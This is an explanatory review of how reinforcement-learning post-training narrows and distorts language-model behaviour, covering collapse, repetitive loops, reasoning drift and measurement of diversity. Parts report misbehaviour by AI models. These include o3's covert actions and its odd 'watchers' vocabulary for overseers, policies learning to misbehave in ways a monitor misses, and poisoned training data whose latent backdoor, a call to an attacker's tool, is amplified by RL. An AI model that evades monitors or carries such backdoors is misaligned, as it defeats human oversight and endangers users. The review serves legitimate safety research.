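In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models in four environments. In Bandit, the model chooses once between two options that have uncertain payoffs and are labelled with professions such as teacher and engineer. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto targets, and some bad pushes can't be undone. In Frozen Lake, it crosses a slippery grid and doesn't always move in the direction it chose. The fourth is WebShop, the simulated online shop.

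Both PPO and GRPO worked on WebShop, where the model did well from the start. In Bandit and Sokoban, performance rose and then collapsed, and the collapse came later under PPO than under GRPO. Early Bandit responses contained varied reasoning about what the labels implied, while late ones repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the echo trap. They compare it to model collapse, although here the reward reinforces whatever wording came before a success.

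Three signs marked the collapse in their PPO runs.

| Environment | Rewards for the same task become alike | Average reward | Gradients spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Sharp fall in spread at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Smallest spread around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

After the gradients spiked, recovery was unlikely. The standard deviation of rewards gave about 50 steps' warning in two environments and none in Sokoban. It is also ambiguous, because when rewards are 0 or 1 it equals 0.22 whether the agent succeeds 95% or 5% of the time. In the GRPO runs on Bandit and Sokoban, entropy jumped or moved erratically instead of falling.

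*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a spiral that may help explain the spikes. In agents trained with GRPO to use a search engine, the probabilities of both correct and incorrect responses stalled or fell early in training, and the decline then reinforced itself. One possible reason is that, under a softmax, the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token at 90% and 0.9 for one at 10%. The same advantage therefore produces a larger update as responses become less likely.

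*RAGEN* proposes a remedy called StarPO-S, which trains only on the tasks whose rewards vary most between attempts, by default the top 25%. It also estimates the baseline with PPO's critic, removes the KL penalty and adds Clip-Higher. On Frozen Lake with PPO, keeping 75% of the rollouts kept training stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. The filtering helped GRPO less than PPO.

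Even when training was stable, the average reasoning text shrank over 200 steps, from 66 tokens to 18 in Bandit and from 307 to 90 in Sokoban. Some of this shortening may be harmless, since a Sokoban agent trained to act without reasoning did about as well as one trained to reason (20.7% against 21.5%). In Bandit, however, reasoning raised success on new labels from 81% to 100%, so the reasoning was useful there. The reward depended only on success, and Wang and colleagues found incoherent reasoning that received full reward because the actions happened to work.

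### Varied reasoning that ignores the task

An agent can also fall back on stock reasoning while its entropy stays high. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, call this template collapse and explain it with an identity from information theory:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Here X is the prompt and Z is the reasoning. H(Z | X) measures how much the reasoning varies for a given prompt, and entropy logs approximate it. The mutual information, I(X; Z), measures how much the reasoning depends on the prompt. Suppose there are four equally likely prompts and four stock texts. A policy that picks a text at random for every prompt has 2 bits of conditional entropy and no mutual information. A policy that gives each prompt a different, fitting text has no conditional entropy and 2 bits of mutual information. The first policy would show higher entropy in the logs, although its reasoning is unrelated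 to the task.

Across the runs, an estimate of mutual information correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy correlated at between −0.11 and −0.14. Even the mutual information estimate therefore leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to tasks on which all attempts earn similar rewards. Such tasks give little indication of which reasoning is better, while the KL penalty and entropy bonus continue to influence the model's updates as strongly as before. When the team sorted prompts by reward variance, the task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the KL and entropy terms stayed flat. Their filter keeps the high-variance prompts, much as StarPO-S does. It improved performance and made the reasoning depend more on the prompt in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

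The filter has better support than the explanation. The proof that low variance weakens the task gradient leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can cancel the effect. It is also doubtful that the KL penalty is the cause. The penalty has the same weight on every prompt, but it pulls the policy towards what the reference model would write for that prompt. If the penalty dominated completely, the policy would return to the reference model's reasoning, which does respond to the task. An entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy towards prompt-specific reasoning, so it is the more likely cause.

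### Searching again and again

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) reports that a search agent with four billion parameters issued many nearly identical searches without becoming more accurate when its only reward was F1, a score for the overlap between its answer and the reference answer. Verma stopped the run at around step 600 and does not say how many searches the agent made. Verma's account is based on one practitioner's experience on one or a few processors at a time.

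The full reward adds a bonus for answers grounded in the retrieved text, and charges for the number of searches, redundant searches and invalid actions:

reward = F1 + F1 · σ(F1) · (grounding bonus − charges)

where σ is the logistic function. The multiplier on the bracket is 0.73 for a perfect answer and zero for a completely wrong one. This stops the agent from earning points for good manners while getting the answer wrong. It also means that on a question the agent fails, ten identical searches cost no more than one.

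Training with the full reward did not collapse, unlike training on F1 alone. It is unclear which reward term prevents the repeated searches, because Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250 and had not yet started the run without the redundancy penalty.

Verma also reports that an agent's strategy breaks down before its reward falls. In four unsuccessful runs, the number of turns per episode spiked about 15 steps before the reward fell. The book gives no similar figure for how far the spike precedes a drop in entropy, which fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps in an earlier run. The timing needs confirmation elsewhere, since Verma's summary lists two of the four runs as having learned nothing.

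### "Watchers" and "marinade"

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, published a study of covert misbehaviour that included chains of thought from OpenAI's o3. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" appeared far more often in these chains of thought than in ordinary web text. Some words had a fairly stable meaning, such as "watchers", which often stood for human overseers. Others changed meaning from one passage to the next, as in the phrase "disclaim illusions".

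A reward for style led ChatGPT to mention goblins in its answers, but a reward for solving problems was enough to make o3 use some words more often. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) reports that o3 rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early in its reinforcement learning on capabilities. As that training went on, and before any safety training, the words became more common and referred more often to whoever might be grading or monitoring the model. In five alignment tests, o3 also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and used it loosely for matters of deception, evaluation or alignment.

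There is little evidence that the odd vocabulary is a code models invent to hide their intentions. The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview with Apollo's Bronson Schoen, reports that it grew faster on GPQA, a test of science questions, than on alignment tests. Later models have not clearly stopped using it. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a LessWrong post, finds "marinade" and "illusions" again in published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also quotes Apollo's finding that 0.55% of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, about 34 times the share in GPT-5.

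### Why a reward for the answer leaves the wording free

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, set out to prove that RLVR allows such drift and SFT limits it. For a question x with correct answer y, the expected reward is

Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

summed over all possible reasoning texts z. Any z that leads to y earns the same reward, whether it is clear English or gibberish. They define drift as KL(P ‖ π), averaged over questions, where P is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write. The drift is large when the policy gives very low probability to what people would say.

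Their first theorem is that RLVR puts no upper limit on drift. The proof mixes the starting model with a policy that always writes the least human-like reasoning possible, followed by the correct answer. Increasing the second policy's share never lowers the reward, but it makes the drift grow without bound.

The SFT loss covers every token of the reasoning as well as the answer. If the loss never rises above its starting value, the model can't give the example texts arbitrarily low probability, so the second theorem puts a finite limit on drift. That limit can be enormous because it includes the largest ratio, over all texts, of a text's probability under P to its probability under the training data. For a 100-token text that is twice as likely per token under P, the ratio is about 10³⁰.

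Both theorems describe what can happen in training. The first constructs a path to gibberish mathematically, but ordinary gradient updates may never follow it. It also doesn't include a KL penalty. With a KL penalty, an odd phrase becomes more common at the optimum only if it comes with more correct answers. A phrase can spread without the penalty because it helps, because it was already common in successful rollouts, or by chance.

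### Where the drift appeared

Sullivan and Koller suspect that a model's language drifts when it discovers new behaviour, but stays normal when it only needs to bring out existing skills. They trained three small base models on GSM8K with SFT and with RLVR, with five random seeds for each. To measure legibility, they cut off each reasoning text at various points and had three other small models guess its final answer without seeing the question. The last column compares runs of similar accuracy, and a negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

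| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After SFT | Legibility, RLVR minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.28 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.01 |

The accuracy before training counts a correct first answer even if the model then kept writing. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop, and its reasoning did not drift. The reasoning from the Llama and Gemma runs also became harder for other runs of the same model to follow, so each seed seems to have drifted differently. A developer therefore can't assume that another run of the same model will be able to follow the reasoning it is meant to monitor.

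These results fit the hypothesis, but three models and one data set can't separate the novelty of the task from other differences between the models. The test also measures how early a reader can predict the answer, which is different from readability, so a text in plain English scores badly if it leaves the decisive sum to the last line. Some of the published RLVR examples are merely stilted, with sentence after sentence beginning "The number of". Others confuse meanings, as when Llama calls a $100 grooming bill the cost of the dog.

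### Does readable reasoning cost reward?

The third theorem states that loosening any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. From this, Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusion, that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance.

The proof's measure of drift covers answers as well as wording, so the proof does not support that conclusion. P assigns some probability to wrong answers because people sometimes answer wrongly. A policy that never errs assigns those answers zero probability, which makes its drift infinite no matter how plainly it writes.

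Suppose people get a question right 90% of the time, and a policy copies their wording exactly but makes fewer mistakes. Its drift is 0.14 if it errs once in 100 answers, 1.06 if it errs once in a million, and infinite if it never errs. The paper assumes that every combination of reasoning and answer has some probability under P. This guarantees a readable policy with the highest possible reward, one that writes exactly what people write when they are right.

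Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift may be entirely in the answers, but argue that it still matters. If a model repeated people's faulty reasoning on a problem they usually get wrong, but gave the right answer, it would be using the words in a new sense. That is possible, but the model could also find a correct argument that people rarely find and explain it in ordinary sentences.

The practical evidence for a trade-off between readability and performance is stronger than the theorem. The paper cites DeepSeek's finding that a penalty for mixing languages made R1's reasoning more readable but lowered its performance, and a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from reasoning considerably reduced accuracy. These results show a trade-off for particular models and methods, but they don't establish that every readable policy must perform worse. Sullivan and Koller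 have not yet tested the third theorem experimentally.

Reasoning that is hard to read is a problem because developers check chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour, an opportunity that *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes as unique, though imperfect. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that special training cut o3's rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4%, but o3 also became more aware of being tested, which could account for part of the drop. The researchers could examine this only by reading and editing the reasoning. If they had not understood the word "watchers" in it, they might have credited the whole improvement to better behaviour.

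Penalising strange words directly is risky, since a model could learn to write reassuring prose that no longer reflects how it reaches its answer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, advises developers to avoid training reasoning to "look nice", other things being equal. Measuring legibility without rewarding it avoids that problem. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes a score from 0 to 4 for whether a person could follow the text unaided. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence on legibility, but they define it differently, so their models are hard to compare.

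### Sentences that repeat without end

A model sometimes repeats a sentence until it reaches the length limit. The decoding method, the rule for choosing each token, can cause this even when the reward has no fault. Suppose a sentence has ten tokens, and at each one the model gives a 90% probability to the token that copies the previous sentence and 10% to one alternative. At a temperature of 1, the model copies the whole sentence 35% of the time. At 0.5, it does so 88% of the time. If the program always takes the most likely token, the model repeats the sentence until it reaches the limit.

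When a model repeats a passage, each copy becomes part of the text it continues from, which can make another copy more likely. If the chance of escape stayed at 10% per copy, a loop would last ten copies on average. If the chance instead fell from 1/4 after the first copy to 1/9 after the second, 1/16 after the third and so on, half of all loops would never end. This feedback loop occurs within a single response and doesn't change the model's weights.

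Training can cause loops in two ways. The reward may favour repetition. In a 2022 experiment by Korbak and others, cited by Sullivan and Koller, a reward from a sentiment classifier taught models to repeat one token. Training can also make a policy more certain of its usual tokens, which has much the same effect as lowering the temperature. But training can also stop models from generating endless text. Before training, the three base models in the drift experiment answered the question and then kept inventing new questions and answers until they reached the length limit. They learned to stop when trained with a reward based on the last answer.

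Two comparisons help separate decoding from training as causes of repetition. If a loop disappears when the same model samples at a higher temperature, decoding is at least part of the problem. If a loop appears only after reinforcement learning, with decoding settings unchanged, training is the more likely cause.

In the best-known case, users of Google's Gemini shared transcripts in the summer of 2025 in which the model failed at a task and then called itself a disgrace dozens of times in a row. Logan Kilpatrick of Google described the behavior as an infinite looping bug that the company was working to fix. The transcripts can't show whether decoding, SFT or reinforcement learning was responsible, and nobody published comparisons that would separate these causes. Google DeepMind later found that SFT prompts affect how much negative emotion Gemini expresses, which may help explain the tone,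 but it doesn't explain the repetition.

Agents also get stuck repeating actions. *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* describes agents that issue the same command, or an equivalent one, until they run out of time, and reports that they rarely recover. Developers usually cap the number of repeats or abort the run. In *search apis replaced by agents*, softwaredoug (2026) instead had the surrounding program reject any search too similar to an earlier one and ask for further attempts. This improved results slightly with GPT-5-mini. Such a rule needs exceptions, because an agent waiting for a long job to finish has good reason to repeat a status check.

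## How narrowing and loops are detected

A program can recognise a repeated search because both copies are in the same transcript. Repetition across conversations is harder to notice because each user sees only one answer, which may be good. Suppose two chat models each answer "Suggest a name for my cat" ten times. One suggests Luna every time and the other suggests ten different names. Raters give every name 8 out of 10, and each name has a 20% chance of suiting any particular owner.

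| Measure | Ten alike | Ten different |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 8 | 8 |
| Lowest rating | 8 | 8 |
| Distinct answers | 1 | 10 |
| Entropy of the answers | 0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Chance that at least one suits the owner | 20% | 89% |

A reward model produces only ratings, so it can't distinguish the two models. If Luna earned 8.1, the average reward would even rise as the other names disappeared.

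*Evaluation Blindness* defines a set of measurements as blind to a failure when every value looks the same as it would in a healthy system. The blindness is structural if no available signal could expose the failure, and incidental if a suitable monitor exists but nobody has installed it. Blindness to mode collapse is usually incidental, because drawing ten answers to one prompt is enough to expose the cat-name model. The paper argues the point about mode collapse without an experiment, but it cites a case from Pandey's work on deployed agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

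### Measuring the variety that remains

Token entropy takes the least extra computation to measure, since the training program already computes the token probabilities. But it counts differences in wording even when the content is the same. If a model chooses between two equally likely synonyms at each of 20 places in a story, it can produce about a million different texts with the same plot.

The training log can also be misleading. *Evaluation Blindness* describes an error in one GRPO setting of TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. The code corrected the KL term using the average probability ratio over the whole response, when it should have used a separate ratio for each token. For example, token ratios of 0.5, 1 and 3 would all have become 1.5. Loss and reward curves looked normal, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with DeepSeek's published specification.

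Pass@k curves require a program that can check answers, and many samples. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the standard estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With two correct answers out of 16, pass@8 is 77%. Since n must be at least k, measuring pass@256 on 500 problems takes 128,000 answers or more. Developers get the most from the curve by plotting it for the models before and after training and checking whether the two lines cross.

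For open-ended requests, an evaluator can group answers that express the same idea and count the groups, as the public benchmark NoveltyBench does. A plain count treats rare and common ideas alike, so some researchers report an effective number, which is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. If nine answers compare time to a river and one compares it to a thief, the count is two but the effective number is about 1.4. A model that compares time to a river 90% of the time has a 35% chance of doing so ten times in a row, so ten answers with the same idea don't establish that the alternatives are gone.

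A person or a judge model has to sort the answers, and comparing every pair among 50 answers takes 1,225 judgements. Embeddings avoid these judgements because a program can use them to compute the similarity of two texts in a fraction of a second. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the similarity scores mean little without a baseline. These scores are most useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts.

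### Checking what the earlier model could write

All of these measures start from the trained policy's responses, whereas *Escaping Policy Contraction* (ICLR 2026) starts from the responses the SFT model gave before reinforcement learning. Its Support Retention Ratio (SRR) is the share of those responses that still have a non-negligible probability under the trained policy. If the SFT model gave two answers equally often and the policy has dropped one, the SRR is 0.5, while the usual KL divergence stays small.

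The SRR takes fairly little compute. A developer samples the SFT model once, stores the responses, and has each new checkpoint compute their probabilities without generating any text. The result depends on the cut-off below which a probability counts as negligible. A 100-token response with an average probability of 50% per token has a total probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹ even under the model that generated it, so a sensible cut-off has to allow for length. The ratio also ignores how often a policy gives each answer. With a cut-off of 1%, a policy that gives one answer 98% of the time and another 2% of the time scores the same as one that gives each half the time. The ratio falls when a policy stops making mistakes, unless the developer first removes the bad responses, and it can't detect a loss of variety that happened during SFT.

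The same paper proposes a training method, Contraction-Aware PPO (CaPPO), that treats reward, entropy and closeness to the reference model as three goals. At each step it computes a gradient for each goal and takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the three. A small step along that vector improves all three goals, and the vector shrinks to zero when no such step exists. A controller also steers token entropy towards a target. In tests with four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on three preference data sets, CaPPO's win rate was 2 to 4 points higher than PPO's, and its SRR was 0.2 to 0.3 higher. Some of the SRR gain follows directly from the training goals, which include staying close to the reference model. The higher win rate is more surprising, since staying closer to the reference model often lowers reward.

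### Ten plots that are the same plot

A model trained for variety may vary only in the ways its developer chose to measure. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested for this in creative writing. Earlier work had judged diversity-preserving training by differences in wording and in embeddings. The paper examined two features of stories that those measures can miss: the emotional arc, meaning how the mood rises and falls, and the type of opening. Both became less varied even in models trained with methods meant to preserve diversity.

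Ten stories about different heroes can share few words yet all open with the weather and move from grief to reconciliation, a pattern a reader would notice after a few stories. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that preference data contain implicit signals favouring certain patterns, which training exploits and amplifies. Typicality bias, the preference for familiar text that Zhang and colleagues measured in raters, could supply such a signal.

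The finding weakens many claims that a remedy "preserves diversity", including some of the more encouraging results for chat models, which rest on embeddings or on a judge's count of distinct answers. An evaluator can use a judge model to label story arcs and openings, but only after someone has thought to look at them, and there is no complete list of the ways stories can be alike.

### Does the reward favour the habit?

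A developer who suspects a particular unwanted habit can test for it directly. The most informative test compares the rewards of outputs with and without the trait, as OpenAI did for its creature words. The main difficulty is finding enough examples. If rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the trait adds 0.1, it takes about 800 outputs of each kind for the gap to reach two standard errors. If a word appears in one answer in a thousand, collecting 800 examples would take about 800,000 rollouts.

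Editing answers requires fewer samples. The developer adds the trait to a copy of an answer and scores both versions. Most other differences cancel, so if the score gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 across pairs, 36 pairs give the same precision. However, the reward model may react to a clumsy edit instead of the trait.

The reward gap also gives a rough forecast. Let p be the share of responses with the trait, and let w be the factor by which an update multiplies a response's probability. The change in p is exactly the covariance between having the trait and w. If w rises in proportion to reward, with η setting the size of the step, this becomes

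change in p = η · p · (1 − p) · (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose η times the reward gap is 0.1. A trait that starts at 0.1% of responses takes about 24 updates to reach 1%, then fewer than 50 more to reach half. A habit can therefore be hard to notice for the first third of the time it takes to become dominant. When the reward is a sum of several parts, the gap is the sum of their gaps, so a developer can work out whether the correctness score, the style score or the length penalty is making the trait spread.

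Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, reports verifying the framework empirically across reinforcement-learning pipelines. They developed it because arguments about why training produces misaligned traits have been mostly qualitative, and a developer who knows which pressure is responsible can change that pressure instead of penalising the result.

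The simple covariance formula doesn't account for the parameters that responses share, which mean that an update favouring one trait can also change another. Biologists have the same problem with inherited traits, and Lande's 1979 equation handles it by multiplying the selection strengths by a matrix of the traits' variances and covariances. Suppose selection acts on length with a strength of −0.1 and on careful checking with a strength of +0.5. If each trait has a variance of 1 and their covariance is 0.5, length changes by −0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = +0.15, so answers get longer even though the reward mildly disfavours length.

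*Steepest Paths First* (2026) adapts Lande's equation to language models, using the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's outputs are to changes in its parameters. The calculation needs only the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning. On competition mathematics and on logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, it correctly predicted that answers would lengthen, even though the covariance between length and reward within each prompt suggested they would shorten. With a prompt that demanded a direct answer within 32 tokens, it predicted shortening, and GRPO cut the answers to 8 tokens by the fifth step. Random guessing would get the direction right in all three settings one time in eight, so the method needs more tests, but the results do show that comparing rewards alone can predict the wrong direction.

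### Following traits from checkpoint to checkpoint

Developers can track a trait by giving every checkpoint the same prompts and plotting how often the trait appears. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, did this on a small scale with Qwen3.5-2B, which chose its own rewards during GRPO. Every 50 steps, the checkpoint answered 62 prompts kept out of training, for a total of 744 answers over a 600-step run. A set of 62 answers will almost certainly include a trait that appears in 10% of answers, but has only a 46% chance of including one that appears in 1%.

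The untrained model always denied having feelings, but many trained checkpoints claimed to have them. Some of those checkpoints answered yes to almost any question, so Zhong also filtered them out. Otherwise, the plot would have mixed changes in what the models claimed about themselves with a general tendency to agree.

In the same project, sixty runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, with two versions of the question that asked for a reward. The resulting models behaved very differently. One acted as a loyal party member, for example, and another wrote hyphenated nonsense. Training with an outside reward should be more predictable, but the rate of a trait in one seed is still weak evidence of its rate in another.

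Tracking a named trait can't find a habit that nobody has thought of. Rosu and Wang addressed this by clustering 81,000 transcripts from their auditor experiments. A small model summarised the strategy in each transcript in one paragraph, and a program grouped the summaries by their embeddings. This produced 14 types of strategy, and they plotted which became more common during training. The same procedure could reveal a favourite metaphor or plot if the summaries included it, but a summary of what an answer recommends would probably omit a habit such as mentioning goblins.

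Another approach is to examine the model's activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares activations on the first few tokens of random text before and after fine-tuning. Adding the difference to the model's activations makes it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, so an investigator can learn what the training was about without guessing in advance. The method requires the model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. The results concern narrow training, and after a full post-training run the difference would probably mix many changes.

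### Before, during and after training

Before reinforcement learning begins, a developer can run the edited-pair test on the reward and measure how common various traits already are. The starting rates matter because early differences grow, an effect that Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". But a trait that starts out rare can still become common. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) used poisoned SFT data to teach agents to call a tool controlled by an attacker. After SFT, the attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others.

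The reward and the reinforcement-learning data were sound. The tool returned correct answers, so calling it increased the reward. If the behavior occurs in 0.1% of samples, even a test of 1,000 samples has a 37% chance of missing it. Scoring answers written with and without the tool would have revealed the incentive, but only someone who already suspected the tool would have known to compare them. Auditing models helped little because only 4.5% of their alarms were correct, or about 21 false alarms for each real one.

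During training, the developer can run the variety measures and trait prompts on each saved checkpoint. Saving early checkpoints also lets the developer average late weights with early ones, as in the Countdown experiments. It is safer to keep at least some of the variety and trait measurements out of the reward. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a policy penalised by a monitor can learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, so a monitor that works early in training may detect nothing later. Diversity scores used in the reward have the same weakness.

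Hu and colleagues propose another use for the monitor, in a method called GRAFT. When the monitor flags a response as cheating, GRAFT confines that response's update to a separate set of parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In small models with simple monitors, this also prevented some kinds of cheating that the monitors couldn't detect. Nobody has yet shown that the method works against verbal habits or a loss of variety.

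Developers increasingly use auditing models to probe a trained model before release. Rosu and Wang note that these auditors often produce unrealistic investigations, and that most production systems failed on AuditBench, a test set of models with hidden behaviours, when its target models had been hardened against them. Hands-on testing remains useful for traits that nobody has defined. For GPT-4o, testers' sense that the model was slightly off was a better guide than the A/B test.

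### What outsiders can check

Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question fifty times, count the answers, and repeat the test when a new version appears. This can show that the model defaults to a narrow range of answers or favours a particular word, but not which stage of training caused it. It also requires someone to look for the problem. According to *Evaluation Blindness*, when GPT-4's behaviour changed in March 2023, developers noticed after about a week and reported it on forums, but no monitoring system had raised an alarm.

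Published checkpoints allow much stronger tests. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeats a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR. The original study looked for models that care more about pleasing the grader than about doing the task. Its method uses invented documents to teach a model what its grader and another authority like, then tests which of the two the model tries to please. Repeating this from different points in the training run can show whether reinforcement learning changes whom the model tries to please. The effect did not appear in Olmo 3. One person did this work during a training course and published the code and every test output, so others can check the result.

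An outsider with the same checkpoints could compute the SRR, draw pass@k curves and compare activations. The reward comparison also requires the rewards and rollouts, which companies rarely publish for their commercial models, so an outside evaluator would need access to the company's internal data. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards what it calls embedded evaluations, which might provide that access.
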